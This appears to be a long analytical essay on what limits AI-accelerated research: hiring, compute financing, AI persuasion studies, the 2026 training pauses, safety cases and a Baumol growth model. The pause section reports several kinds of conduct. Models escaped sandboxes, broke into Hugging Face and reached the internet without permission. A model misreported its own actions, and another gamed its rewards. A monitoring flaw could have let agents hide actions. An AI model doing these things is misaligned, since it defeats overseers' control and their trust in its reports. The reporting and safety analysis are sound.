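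Meta's offers suggest that laboratories already valued a small number of researchers this highly in 2025. But high pay doesn't necessarily mean that losing a researcher would create a high risk of delay. Several companies were bidding for the same people, which would raise their pay even if each could be replaced within a week. A researcher may also be worth $200 million because her ideas save billions of dollars in computing power.

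When an expert leaves, work on the next model might resume within days if her agents have kept good records and a colleague can direct them. But if she is the only person who can recognise that a large training run is going wrong, the laboratory may have to pause the run or accept a greater chance of failure, and it might then spend months looking for a replacement. The refusals of billion-dollar offers suggest that money doesn't always shorten the search.

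A laboratory can prepare for this by training a second person before it needs one. The problem would also be less serious if AI had better research taste, because the expert's judgment would be less scarce. Until then, a laboratory needs someone, who can be a human, to recruit and keep perhaps a few dozen exceptional people. According to eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, Zuckerberg went through research papers, listed their most-cited authors and interviewed candidates himself. He wrote in his memo that he had spent "the past few months" meeting people for the new group. This took a lot of one executive's time, but the rest of the laboratory could keep working. Leaders can more easily do the recruiting themselves as research teams get smaller.

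### AI as a job interviewer

AI can already take over part of the hiring process. Jabarian and Henkel tested this in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, 67,056 of them were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned these applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The main comparison excludes applicants who were offered the choice, which leaves 53,660 applications.

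The AI agent spoke to applicants and told them at the start that it was an AI. It used the same interview guide as the human recruiters and could adapt its follow-up questions to the answers. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed every applicant's interview and test and decided whether to make an offer.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
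|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered enough of the required topics and opened and closed naturally | 39% | 42% |
| Applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 10 more offers, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the recruiters surveyed had predicted worse interviews, and about half had predicted that fewer hires would stay. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

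Judging by the transcripts, this may be because the AI covered more topics on average and drew out more of the kind of answers that recruiters associate with good candidates. Human interviewers vary in what they ask and how closely they follow the guide, so their reports differ partly because of the interviewer rather than the applicant. An AI agent reduces this variation. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, but they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person.

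Applicants found the AI conversations less natural, 5% ended theirs because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7%. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews. This cancels some of the time saved. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the company after the study ended, but the company had no part in the analysis.

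We can infer little from these results about how well AI could recruit top researchers. Jabarian himself thinks current voice agents suit jobs with many applicants and a structured interview. PSG needed to find suitable people among tens of thousands of applicants, whereas Meta already knew a good deal about the work of the OpenAI researchers it approached and needed to persuade them to join. The AI interviewer did not discourage applicants from accepting offers, since acceptance rates were similar in both groups, but it did not have to persuade anyone to leave a well-paid job. An earlier study that Jabarian and Henkel cite found AI less effective than people at debt-collection calls, where the whole task was persuasion.

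## Raising money for computing power

Meta can pay for data centres out of its existing business, but OpenAI's sales don't cover its costs. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, cites Financial Times figures showing that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion. Investors, suppliers and lenders have to make up the difference, and any of them can refuse. OpenAI's dealings with them in 2025 and 2026 show how much of the wait for new computing power comes from persuading people rather than building things.

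### From the pitch to a working cluster

OpenAI pitched a new company, Stargate, at the White House on 21 January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, beginning with $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, took financial responsibility, and OpenAI would run the operation. The other first shareholders were the cloud-computing company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX.

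By then, work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was well under way. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives the early dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* includes a satellite image from September 2025, when two of the eight buildings were probably fully operational.

| Date | Step | Months since construction began |
|---|---|---|
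| August 2024 | Crusoe, the developer, applies to build a gas power plant, and Texas approves it in six days | −1 |
| September 2024 | Construction begins | 0 |
| December 2024 | Crusoe orders 10 gas turbines, and 19 more the following June | 3 |
| January 2025 | OpenAI announces Stargate | 4 |
| March 2025 | OpenAI secures $40 billion from investors | 6 |
| September 2025 | Two buildings are running | 12 |
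| April 2026 | About four buildings are running | 19 |
| By 1 November 2026 | The site reaches its planned computing power | 26 at most |

In April 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projected that the finished site would have the computing power of about a million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the site reached that level by November, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

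The first two buildings were running 12 months after construction began, and the whole site within 26 months. Construction began four months before the announcement, so counting from the announcement gives eight and 22 months, which understates how long the process took.

A second site better shows how long the wait is when the promise comes first. In September 2025 the partners announced five more data centres. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) reports that these brought Stargate's plans to more than $400 billion over three years and 7 gigawatts, where one gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. One of the five is in Shackelford County, just across the county line from Abilene. It had no working computers in April 2026, and Epoch AI expects its tenth building to open in November 2028, just over three years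 after the announcement. Epoch AI allows six months after construction to install and test the equipment in each building. FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* gives a similar estimate of 18 to 36 months from breaking ground to full operation.

Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, so OpenAI didn't have to raise the $31.2 billion for the site by itself. But it had to convince Oracle that it could pay to use the chips, and Oracle then had to convince its own lenders. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reports that Oracle was carrying more than $100 billion of debt to fund its Stargate commitments. Oracle said in November 2026 that it had secured all the money for its current building programme, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). If OpenAI's investors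 lost confidence, Oracle's lenders might well do the same.

### Where persuasion held things up

Most of the waiting in Abilene and Shackelford County is for construction and equipment. OpenAI's largest funding round opened in February 2026 and closed on 31 March, although the negotiations may have started earlier. If two months of fundraising had to come before a 24-month construction project, an AI system that could raise the money instantly would shorten the process from 26 months to 24, or by about 8%.

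Money and engineering can sometimes get around people who won't cooperate. Cleanview reports that a data centre in Northern Virginia might wait seven years for a connection to the electricity grid, and that the large turbines used in ordinary gas power stations also had lead times of up to seven years. The manufacturers did not plan to expand production much, because they had lost money when an earlier gas boom collapsed. Crusoe built its own power plant with smaller turbines derived from jet engines, so it did not need to persuade those manufacturers to make more large ones.

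Officials are harder to bypass. Texas approved Crusoe's plant in six days in 2024, but in 2026 the state stopped approving gas plants for data centres for two months. When it resumed in November, it issued a permit for 620 gas engines at a site in Shackelford County (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). The previous permit covered less than half of the site's needs. Builders kept working during the pause, so it may have caused no delay. The next interruption could be longer, since Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has said she would pause all permits for data centres until new safeguards are in place.

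OpenAI also has to win over the people who live near its sites. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reports that the company offered commitments to residents near a planned site in Georgia, hoping to avoid the opposition that other projects had met. *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in November the company was considering calling data centres "compute campuses". A long local dispute could delay a site even when the money for it is available.

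Negotiations between companies can fail too. From mid-2025 OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe discussed expanding Abilene from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2.0, but they gave up in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* repeats Bloomberg's explanation that the financing terms were difficult and OpenAI kept changing its forecasts of how much capacity it needed. Electricity for the expansion was also about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling much better chips. A more persuasive negotiator might have improved the terms, but the electricity would not have arrived any sooner. OpenAI moved the planned capacity to other sites, and its agreement with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts elsewhere remained in place. Crusoe found another customer in Microsoft, which took the neighbouring site.

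### A good round and a disappointing one

OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in the round that closed in March 2026. Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* notes that the company had originally aimed for $110 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each.

That autumn OpenAI tried to raise another $30 billion or more, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, to fund itself until it could sell shares to the public in 2027. *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that investors resisted the price and OpenAI cut it to $1.25 trillion. By 6 November OpenAI had received about $11 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that the total could reach $20 billion. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела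 інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* relays a CNBC figure of $15 billion for the round.

Changed conditions probably affected OpenAI's fundraising more than its leaders' skill at persuasion, which is unlikely to have become much worse in seven months. Technology shares had fallen, and investors doubted whether so many data centres would pay for themselves. Some had already put large sums into AI companies, and others wanted to see the price of Anthropic's shares before investing. The American midterm elections had also raised the prospect of new obstacles to building data centres. A better pitch might still have brought in a few billion more.

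A promise of money may also come with conditions. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* that $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI selling shares to the public or achieving artificial general intelligence. Sam Altman later ruled out a public share sale in 2026, citing AI safety. Nvidia pledged $100 billion in 2025 but provided only $10 billion at first, according to *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*.

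Even so, OpenAI seems to have had time to spare. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the March round was worth $87 billion. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that the company would use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. If the other investors paid in full, the March round could cover this $85 billion without the autumn round and leave about $2 billion.

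This is a rough estimate, and it depends on OpenAI tripling its revenue to $105 billion in 2027. If revenue came in 10% below that and costs stayed the same, the company would use up another $10.5 billion, far more than the $2 billion left over. OpenAI also raised the computing target it gave investors from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In the July presentation, OpenAI projected that it would use up $278 billion in cash, more than three times the unconditional part of the March round. It can therefore get through a disappointing round, but only if it keeps raising money afterward.

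### Other ways of paying

Laboratories can also get money from a parent company, a rich founder or their customers. Each source changes who has to be persuaded.

| Source of money | Example | Who has to agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investors | OpenAI | Funds, suppliers and lenders | Markets can turn during a round |
| A parent company | Google, Meta | The parent's leaders, who answer to shareholders | Other divisions want the same money |
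| A founder's fund | DeepSeek until 2026 | The founder | The fund may be too small |
| Customers | Anthropic, in part | Buyers of its products | The laboratory needs computers before it can sell |

Google and Meta pay for much of their computing with money from established businesses, mainly advertising. A research leader there has to persuade a chief executive, which is usually quicker than persuading dozens of investment funds. But the executive can give the money to someone else, and Meta's research and product teams reportedly competed for computers in 2025. Shareholders who dislike the spending can sell their shares, so the companies' leaders can't ignore outside opinion.

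DeepSeek avoided outside investors until 2026 by relying on High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* cites Reuters reports that the company turned to outside investors to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits. In June, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), of which Liang supplied some 20 billion yuan.

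The terms favoured Liang heavily. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that nearly all the investors accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, even though he had told them that research mattered more to him than short-term profits. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he told investors several times that he aimed to build artificial general intelligence. The company's rumoured valuation was $10 billion in April, and by June it was over $50 billion. Investors probably gave more weight to DeepSeek's models than they would have given to any presentation, so success in research can reduce the need for skill with people.

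By July DeepSeek was planning a second round of up to 50 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists Tencent, China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors that appeared in official records in November. More money won't necessarily buy the computers DeepSeek wants, because American export controls block its access to the best chips. An analyst cited in Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* says DeepSeek therefore has no reason to match its American rivals' budgets.

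Anthropic gets a growing amount of money from customers. AI companies often report this income as a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For example, OpenAI's revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026 is a run rate of $24 billion. Such figures, including Anthropic's, are unaudited and assume customers will keep paying at the same rate for a year. Customers have to like the product and trust the company with their data, though they don't read a business plan before they subscribe.

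Anthropic still needs investors despite its revenue. Rai reports that it raised close to $100 billion in 2026, including $65 billion in May. It also relies on Amazon, which owns the 1,037-megawatt New Carlisle data centre that Epoch AI lists as the second largest in the world. The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation* describes the cycle that OpenAI is counting on, in which more computing leads to better models, better products, higher revenue and then more computing. A company in this cycle has to pay for each new cluster before it earns anything, so faster growth widens the gap between the company's spending and its revenue.

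### Does research have to wait for the next round?

A laboratory can reuse a cluster after training a model on it, so the processors in Abilene can run one experiment after another for years. If turning a new funding round into a working cluster takes two years, a laboratory that needs six months for each research cycle completes four cycles in that time. If AI cuts the cycle to one month, the laboratory completes 24. AI progress could therefore speed up greatly, and perhaps run into other limits, before the next funding round affected research.

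Better methods let laboratories do more research with the computers they already have. If Meta is right that it could match its Maverick model with a tenth of the training compute, a cluster could now train ten such models in the time it once took to train one. Laboratories can also take processors away from paying customers and use them for research, at least for a while. In 2025, partners also committed money to clusters that should open in 2028, so a laboratory that failed to raise money in late 2026 might not run short of new buildings until 2028 or later.

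But a laboratory that rents its computers has to keep paying for them. OpenAI doesn't own the chips in Abilene, and if it ran out of cash it could lose the use of them long before they wore out. Moving chips from serving customers to research would reduce revenue, so the cash would run out sooner. How long a laboratory can put off raising money therefore depends on its cash as well as the number of chips installed.

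Experiments also compete for the same processors, and agents that can propose thousands of experiments will fill any cluster. Each generation of leading models has cost several times more to train than the last. Suppose a training run takes 10% of what a cluster can do in a year, and each new generation needs three times as much computing as the last. The table compares this with a laboratory whose algorithmic efficiency doubles with every generation, so its needs grow by only 50% each time.

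| Generation | Share of a year's computing, with no gain in efficiency | Share if efficiency doubles each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 15% |
| Third | 90% | 23% |
| Fourth | 270% | 34% |
| Fifth | 810% | 51% |
| Sixth | 2,430% | 76% |

Without the gain in efficiency, training the fourth model would occupy the entire cluster for 2.7 years. With it, the laboratory could train six generations before any run needed more than a year of the cluster's time, though later runs would leave less and less time for experiments.

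Fundraising can thus take longer without delaying research if most of the acceleration comes from better ideas and happens within about two years. If every large advance needs a larger cluster, the laboratory has to go back to investors repeatedly, and a faster research cycle may leave it waiting for them, as in the earlier example of a 90-day funding round. It would then wait even longer for the cluster to be built. How far better ideas can replace computing power is an open question in economics.

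### Could AI persuade investors?

AI is already better than most people at some kinds of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

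| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This coaching narrowed the gap only slightly. The AI did no better than the coached debaters once it was slowed to human speed and limited to messages of about 50 words instead of nearly 300. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under these limits. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from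 how much information it can supply, and less from charm or sympathy.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, or to the control AI. Compared with the control conversations, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

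A person who gives away part of a £1 bonus has little reason to check what the charity does with it, but an investor who puts $10 billion into a laboratory will read its accounts and contracts, hire lawyers and ask who is liable if something goes wrong. Investors can also ask for conditions, as Amazon did, or wait for a better offer elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results might not apply to larger sums, spoken negotiation or people who already know each other.

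The way the AI won in the policy experiments would be a disadvantage with investors. Inaccurate claims in those experiments were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. An investor's advisers can identify inaccurate claims, and a false statement about a company's finances may lead to a lawsuit. The laboratory would have to check each claim before sending it, which would reduce the speed that had given the AI its advantage.

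The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They also offered the donors a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first, and detected no effect from either Claude or the canvassers. A laboratory that needs money every year therefore can't rely on one conversation to still have an effect at the next round.

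AI can still save a laboratory time by quickly drafting answers to investors' many requests for written information, and investors could use AI to read those answers. Neither use would have removed the wait for prospective investors to decide in autumn 2026, when OpenAI gave them until 30 October to commit and had received the first $11 billion by 6 November.

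## Waiting for approval: the training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, in most cases because their models had got into other people's computer systems or past restrictions on internet access. Neither company had run out of computers or money. Outsiders rarely learn that a training run has paused, let alone why it resumed, so these pauses are unusually direct evidence of whether AI research has to wait for approval and whether skill in persuasion would shorten the wait.

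### What stopped, and for how long

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July, models OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

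On 7 August, OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, its next major model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model at this "Critical" level needs safeguards during development even if nobody plans to release it. OpenAI therefore held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

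Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

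At the end of September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said that Astra was not one of the models in the training pause.

Anthropic's main pause followed several incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its higher-risk training environments for "several weeks". Twelve days earlier, Axios had reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Companies can evidently pause training for weeks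 before the public hears of it, so there may have been other pauses.

| What stopped | How long | What happened before it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Engineers isolated the training systems better and extended monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Until 28 August; OpenAI gives no starting date | OpenAI set and met stricter safety and security requirements |
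| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | AI agents attacked the defences, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they found |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | OpenAI hoped to train new models from the same base |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic installed an automatic monitor, though some environments stayed closed |

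Anthropic had also held back work before these incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic also decided to delay the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said this decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

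### What ended the pauses

Both companies describe the work done during the pauses mostly as engineering. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff reviewed the paused work item by item to decide what could safely resume, and some of it needed changes first. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Anthropic told Axios that its pauses were meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

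Some of Anthropic's environments stayed closed because a person had to review them. Reviewing them, like checking Claude's code, takes technical judgment rather than skill in dealing with people.

Managers also had to decide when the repairs were good enough. They had set the requirements themselves, so they could have restarted earlier by accepting more risk. Some employees may well have urged them to do so, while others may have argued for waiting. Neither company mentions such arguments in its statements, and both have an interest in presenting a restart as the result of careful engineering.

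There is no sign that either company had to persuade an outsider before it resumed. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, and by then OpenAI had been training again for three weeks. Anthropic also resumed most of its reinforcement learning while still planning an independent review with METR.

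### Did the pauses delay the next model?

Approval is arguably now on the critical path. OpenAI reports that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. If all 25 days delayed the next model, OpenAI lost about 7% of a year.

The September pause may have done more damage than its length suggests, because it covered internal use as well as training. Any research agents that ran on the paused models had to stop too. A laboratory could use older models or have people do more of the work, but this becomes harder as it automates more of its research. A laboratory that has automated most of its research and can't trust its newest model may lose most of its research capacity until the pause ends.

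Other evidence suggests there was some slack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluation, other research, and product work during the August pause. It released Astra in September, within about a month of announcing the slowdown. Outsiders don't know when it would have released Astra without the slowdown, so they can't tell how many of the lost days mattered. Anthropic's April freeze applied to changes in its training environments, not to training itself.

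The new safeguards also slow research after the pauses end. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it monitors, so the same processors can do about 17% less of that work. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. A more persuasive AI system would not recover the computing power or expert time that these measures use.

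### Safety cases as a condition of training

OpenAI now wants a form of approval to routinely come before training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. Safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about developing AI systems as well as releasing them.

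On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but it doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

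1. The training team explains how it discourages bad behaviour, how it confines the model and how it will monitor the run.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time during the run, training pauses automatically.
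5. If a new problem undermines the safety case, the laboratory pauses every run that the problem affects.

The people to convince all work for the laboratory: the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The board's safety committee could read the safety case, and auditors would get enough access to check it, but the proposal does not give either group the veto that these employees would have. Under the older *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group made recommendations that OpenAI's leadership could accept or reject.

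Approval is harder to get when each reviewer has a veto, because a team that wins over two of three reviewers still can't start its run. Suppose each of the three independently approves 90% of sound safety cases. All three will approve only about 73% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so more than a quarter will fail at the first attempt. Real reviewers talk to one another and see the same evidence, so they would probably agree more often than that.

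The leaders in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This gives them a reason to stop a run if its safety is in doubt, although they work for a company that loses business when its rivals get ahead. OpenAI said it had begun to implement the proposals. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposals cover only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of a finished model.

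### Outside evaluators inside the laboratory

Anthropic has pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study or test AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI gives each evaluator some of the resources its own researchers use, such as unfinished models, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of employee-level access.

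Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

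These terms deal with access and publication, and neither OpenAI nor Apollo describes any power to stop a training run. Apollo could still cause a pause indirectly if its findings alarmed OpenAI's leaders, customers or a government. OpenAI can continue training while Apollo works, so the assessment need not delay the next model. If every run had to wait for a four-month assessment, the wait would be far longer than the pauses of 2026.

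### Approval that should not depend on persuasion

OpenAI hasn't published how it spent the 11 days of its September pause. Suppose repairs took ten days and the final decision took one. An AI system that could win the leaders' consent instantly would have shortened the pause by one day, whereas one that made the repairs ten times faster would have shortened it by nine. OpenAI already uses agents to look for weaknesses and expects AI models to do most security work soon, so the wait may get much shorter even if AI gets no better at dealing with people.

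The leaders' decision would then take up half of the remaining two days, so there would be pressure to hurry it. But the laboratory created the review to stop unsafe runs, and such a review may exist precisely so that persuasion cannot replace evidence. If a persuasive system gets a run approved without providing better evidence, the review has failed. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that inaccurate claims can persuade too. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes misreported its actions, would be a poor choice to argue for the safety of its own training.

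A sensible reviewer faced with a very persuasive applicant would rely less on the written argument and more on tests that someone else can repeat. Those tests have to become more reliable first, and improving them is technical research. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not warn of misbehaviour as severe as its models later showed, so an honest and well-written safety case could still have been wrong.

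Communication still matters during the review. A chief scientist can't judge a confusing document quickly, and a team that has hidden problems before will face more questions next time. Clear writing and a record of honesty could save days without weakening the standard, but charm should not make up for a missing safeguard.

Outsiders may eventually have to approve the end of a pause as well. In September OpenAI proposed international safety standards but said they would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. By December, InfoCom reports, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a shared capability threshold. They left open how this would be enforced and what role governments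 would play. If a law required a regulator's agreement, the laboratory's managers could no longer end a pause themselves, and they might wait a month for an official to check repairs that took a day.

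## A growth model in which the slowest tasks set the pace

Slow approvals are one case of a problem economists have studied across whole economies. Their models can be used to calculate how a few slow tasks affect the pace of everything else.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries whose productivity grows slowly take a larger share.

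Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Ninety of them each make one pair of shoes a day, and the other ten each give nine haircuts a day. Customers always want as many haircuts as pairs of shoes, and they get 90 of each. Then machines let a shoemaker produce ten pairs a day, while a haircut takes as long as before. If everyone kept the same job, there would be 900 pairs of shoes and only 90 haircuts, so many shoemakers become barbers. The economy settles at about 47 shoemakers and 53 barbers, who produce about 474 of each a day.

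A tenfold improvement in shoemaking has therefore raised output only 5.3-fold, and barbers have gone from 10% of the workforce to 53%. Even if shoes took no work, 100 barbers could give only 900 haircuts, ten times the original number.

The name "cost disease" refers to the rising relative price of work that hasn't sped up. A barber could switch to making shoes, so his pay has to keep up with a shoemaker's even though he hasn't become any faster. A haircut used to cost a ninth of a pair of shoes and now costs slightly more than a whole pair.

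### Machines take over the tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds Baumol's observation into a model of automation in which an economy produces its output from many tasks. Machines perform a share β of the tasks, people perform the rest, and β can grow over time.

How much the machines help depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5 and machine work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, firms raise their ratio of machine to human work by only about 5%, so machine work's share of their spending falls. At an elasticity of 1, the shares stay the same. Below 1, economists call the inputs complements, because each is of limited use without the other.

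Aghion and his co-authors assume an elasticity below 1. Their formula for output is:

Y = A × [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. K/β is the number of machines per automated task, and L/(1 − β) is the number of workers per remaining task. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). If it is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

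Y = A / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

If the stock of machines grows without limit while β stays the same, the term β²/K approaches zero and output approaches A × L/(1 − β)². If machines perform half of the tasks, output can never exceed four times what the same workers would produce without machines. As the economy nears that ceiling, extra machines add little, and output grows only as fast as technology and the workforce. Such a ceiling exists whenever the elasticity is below 1, but not at 1 or above, where enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work.

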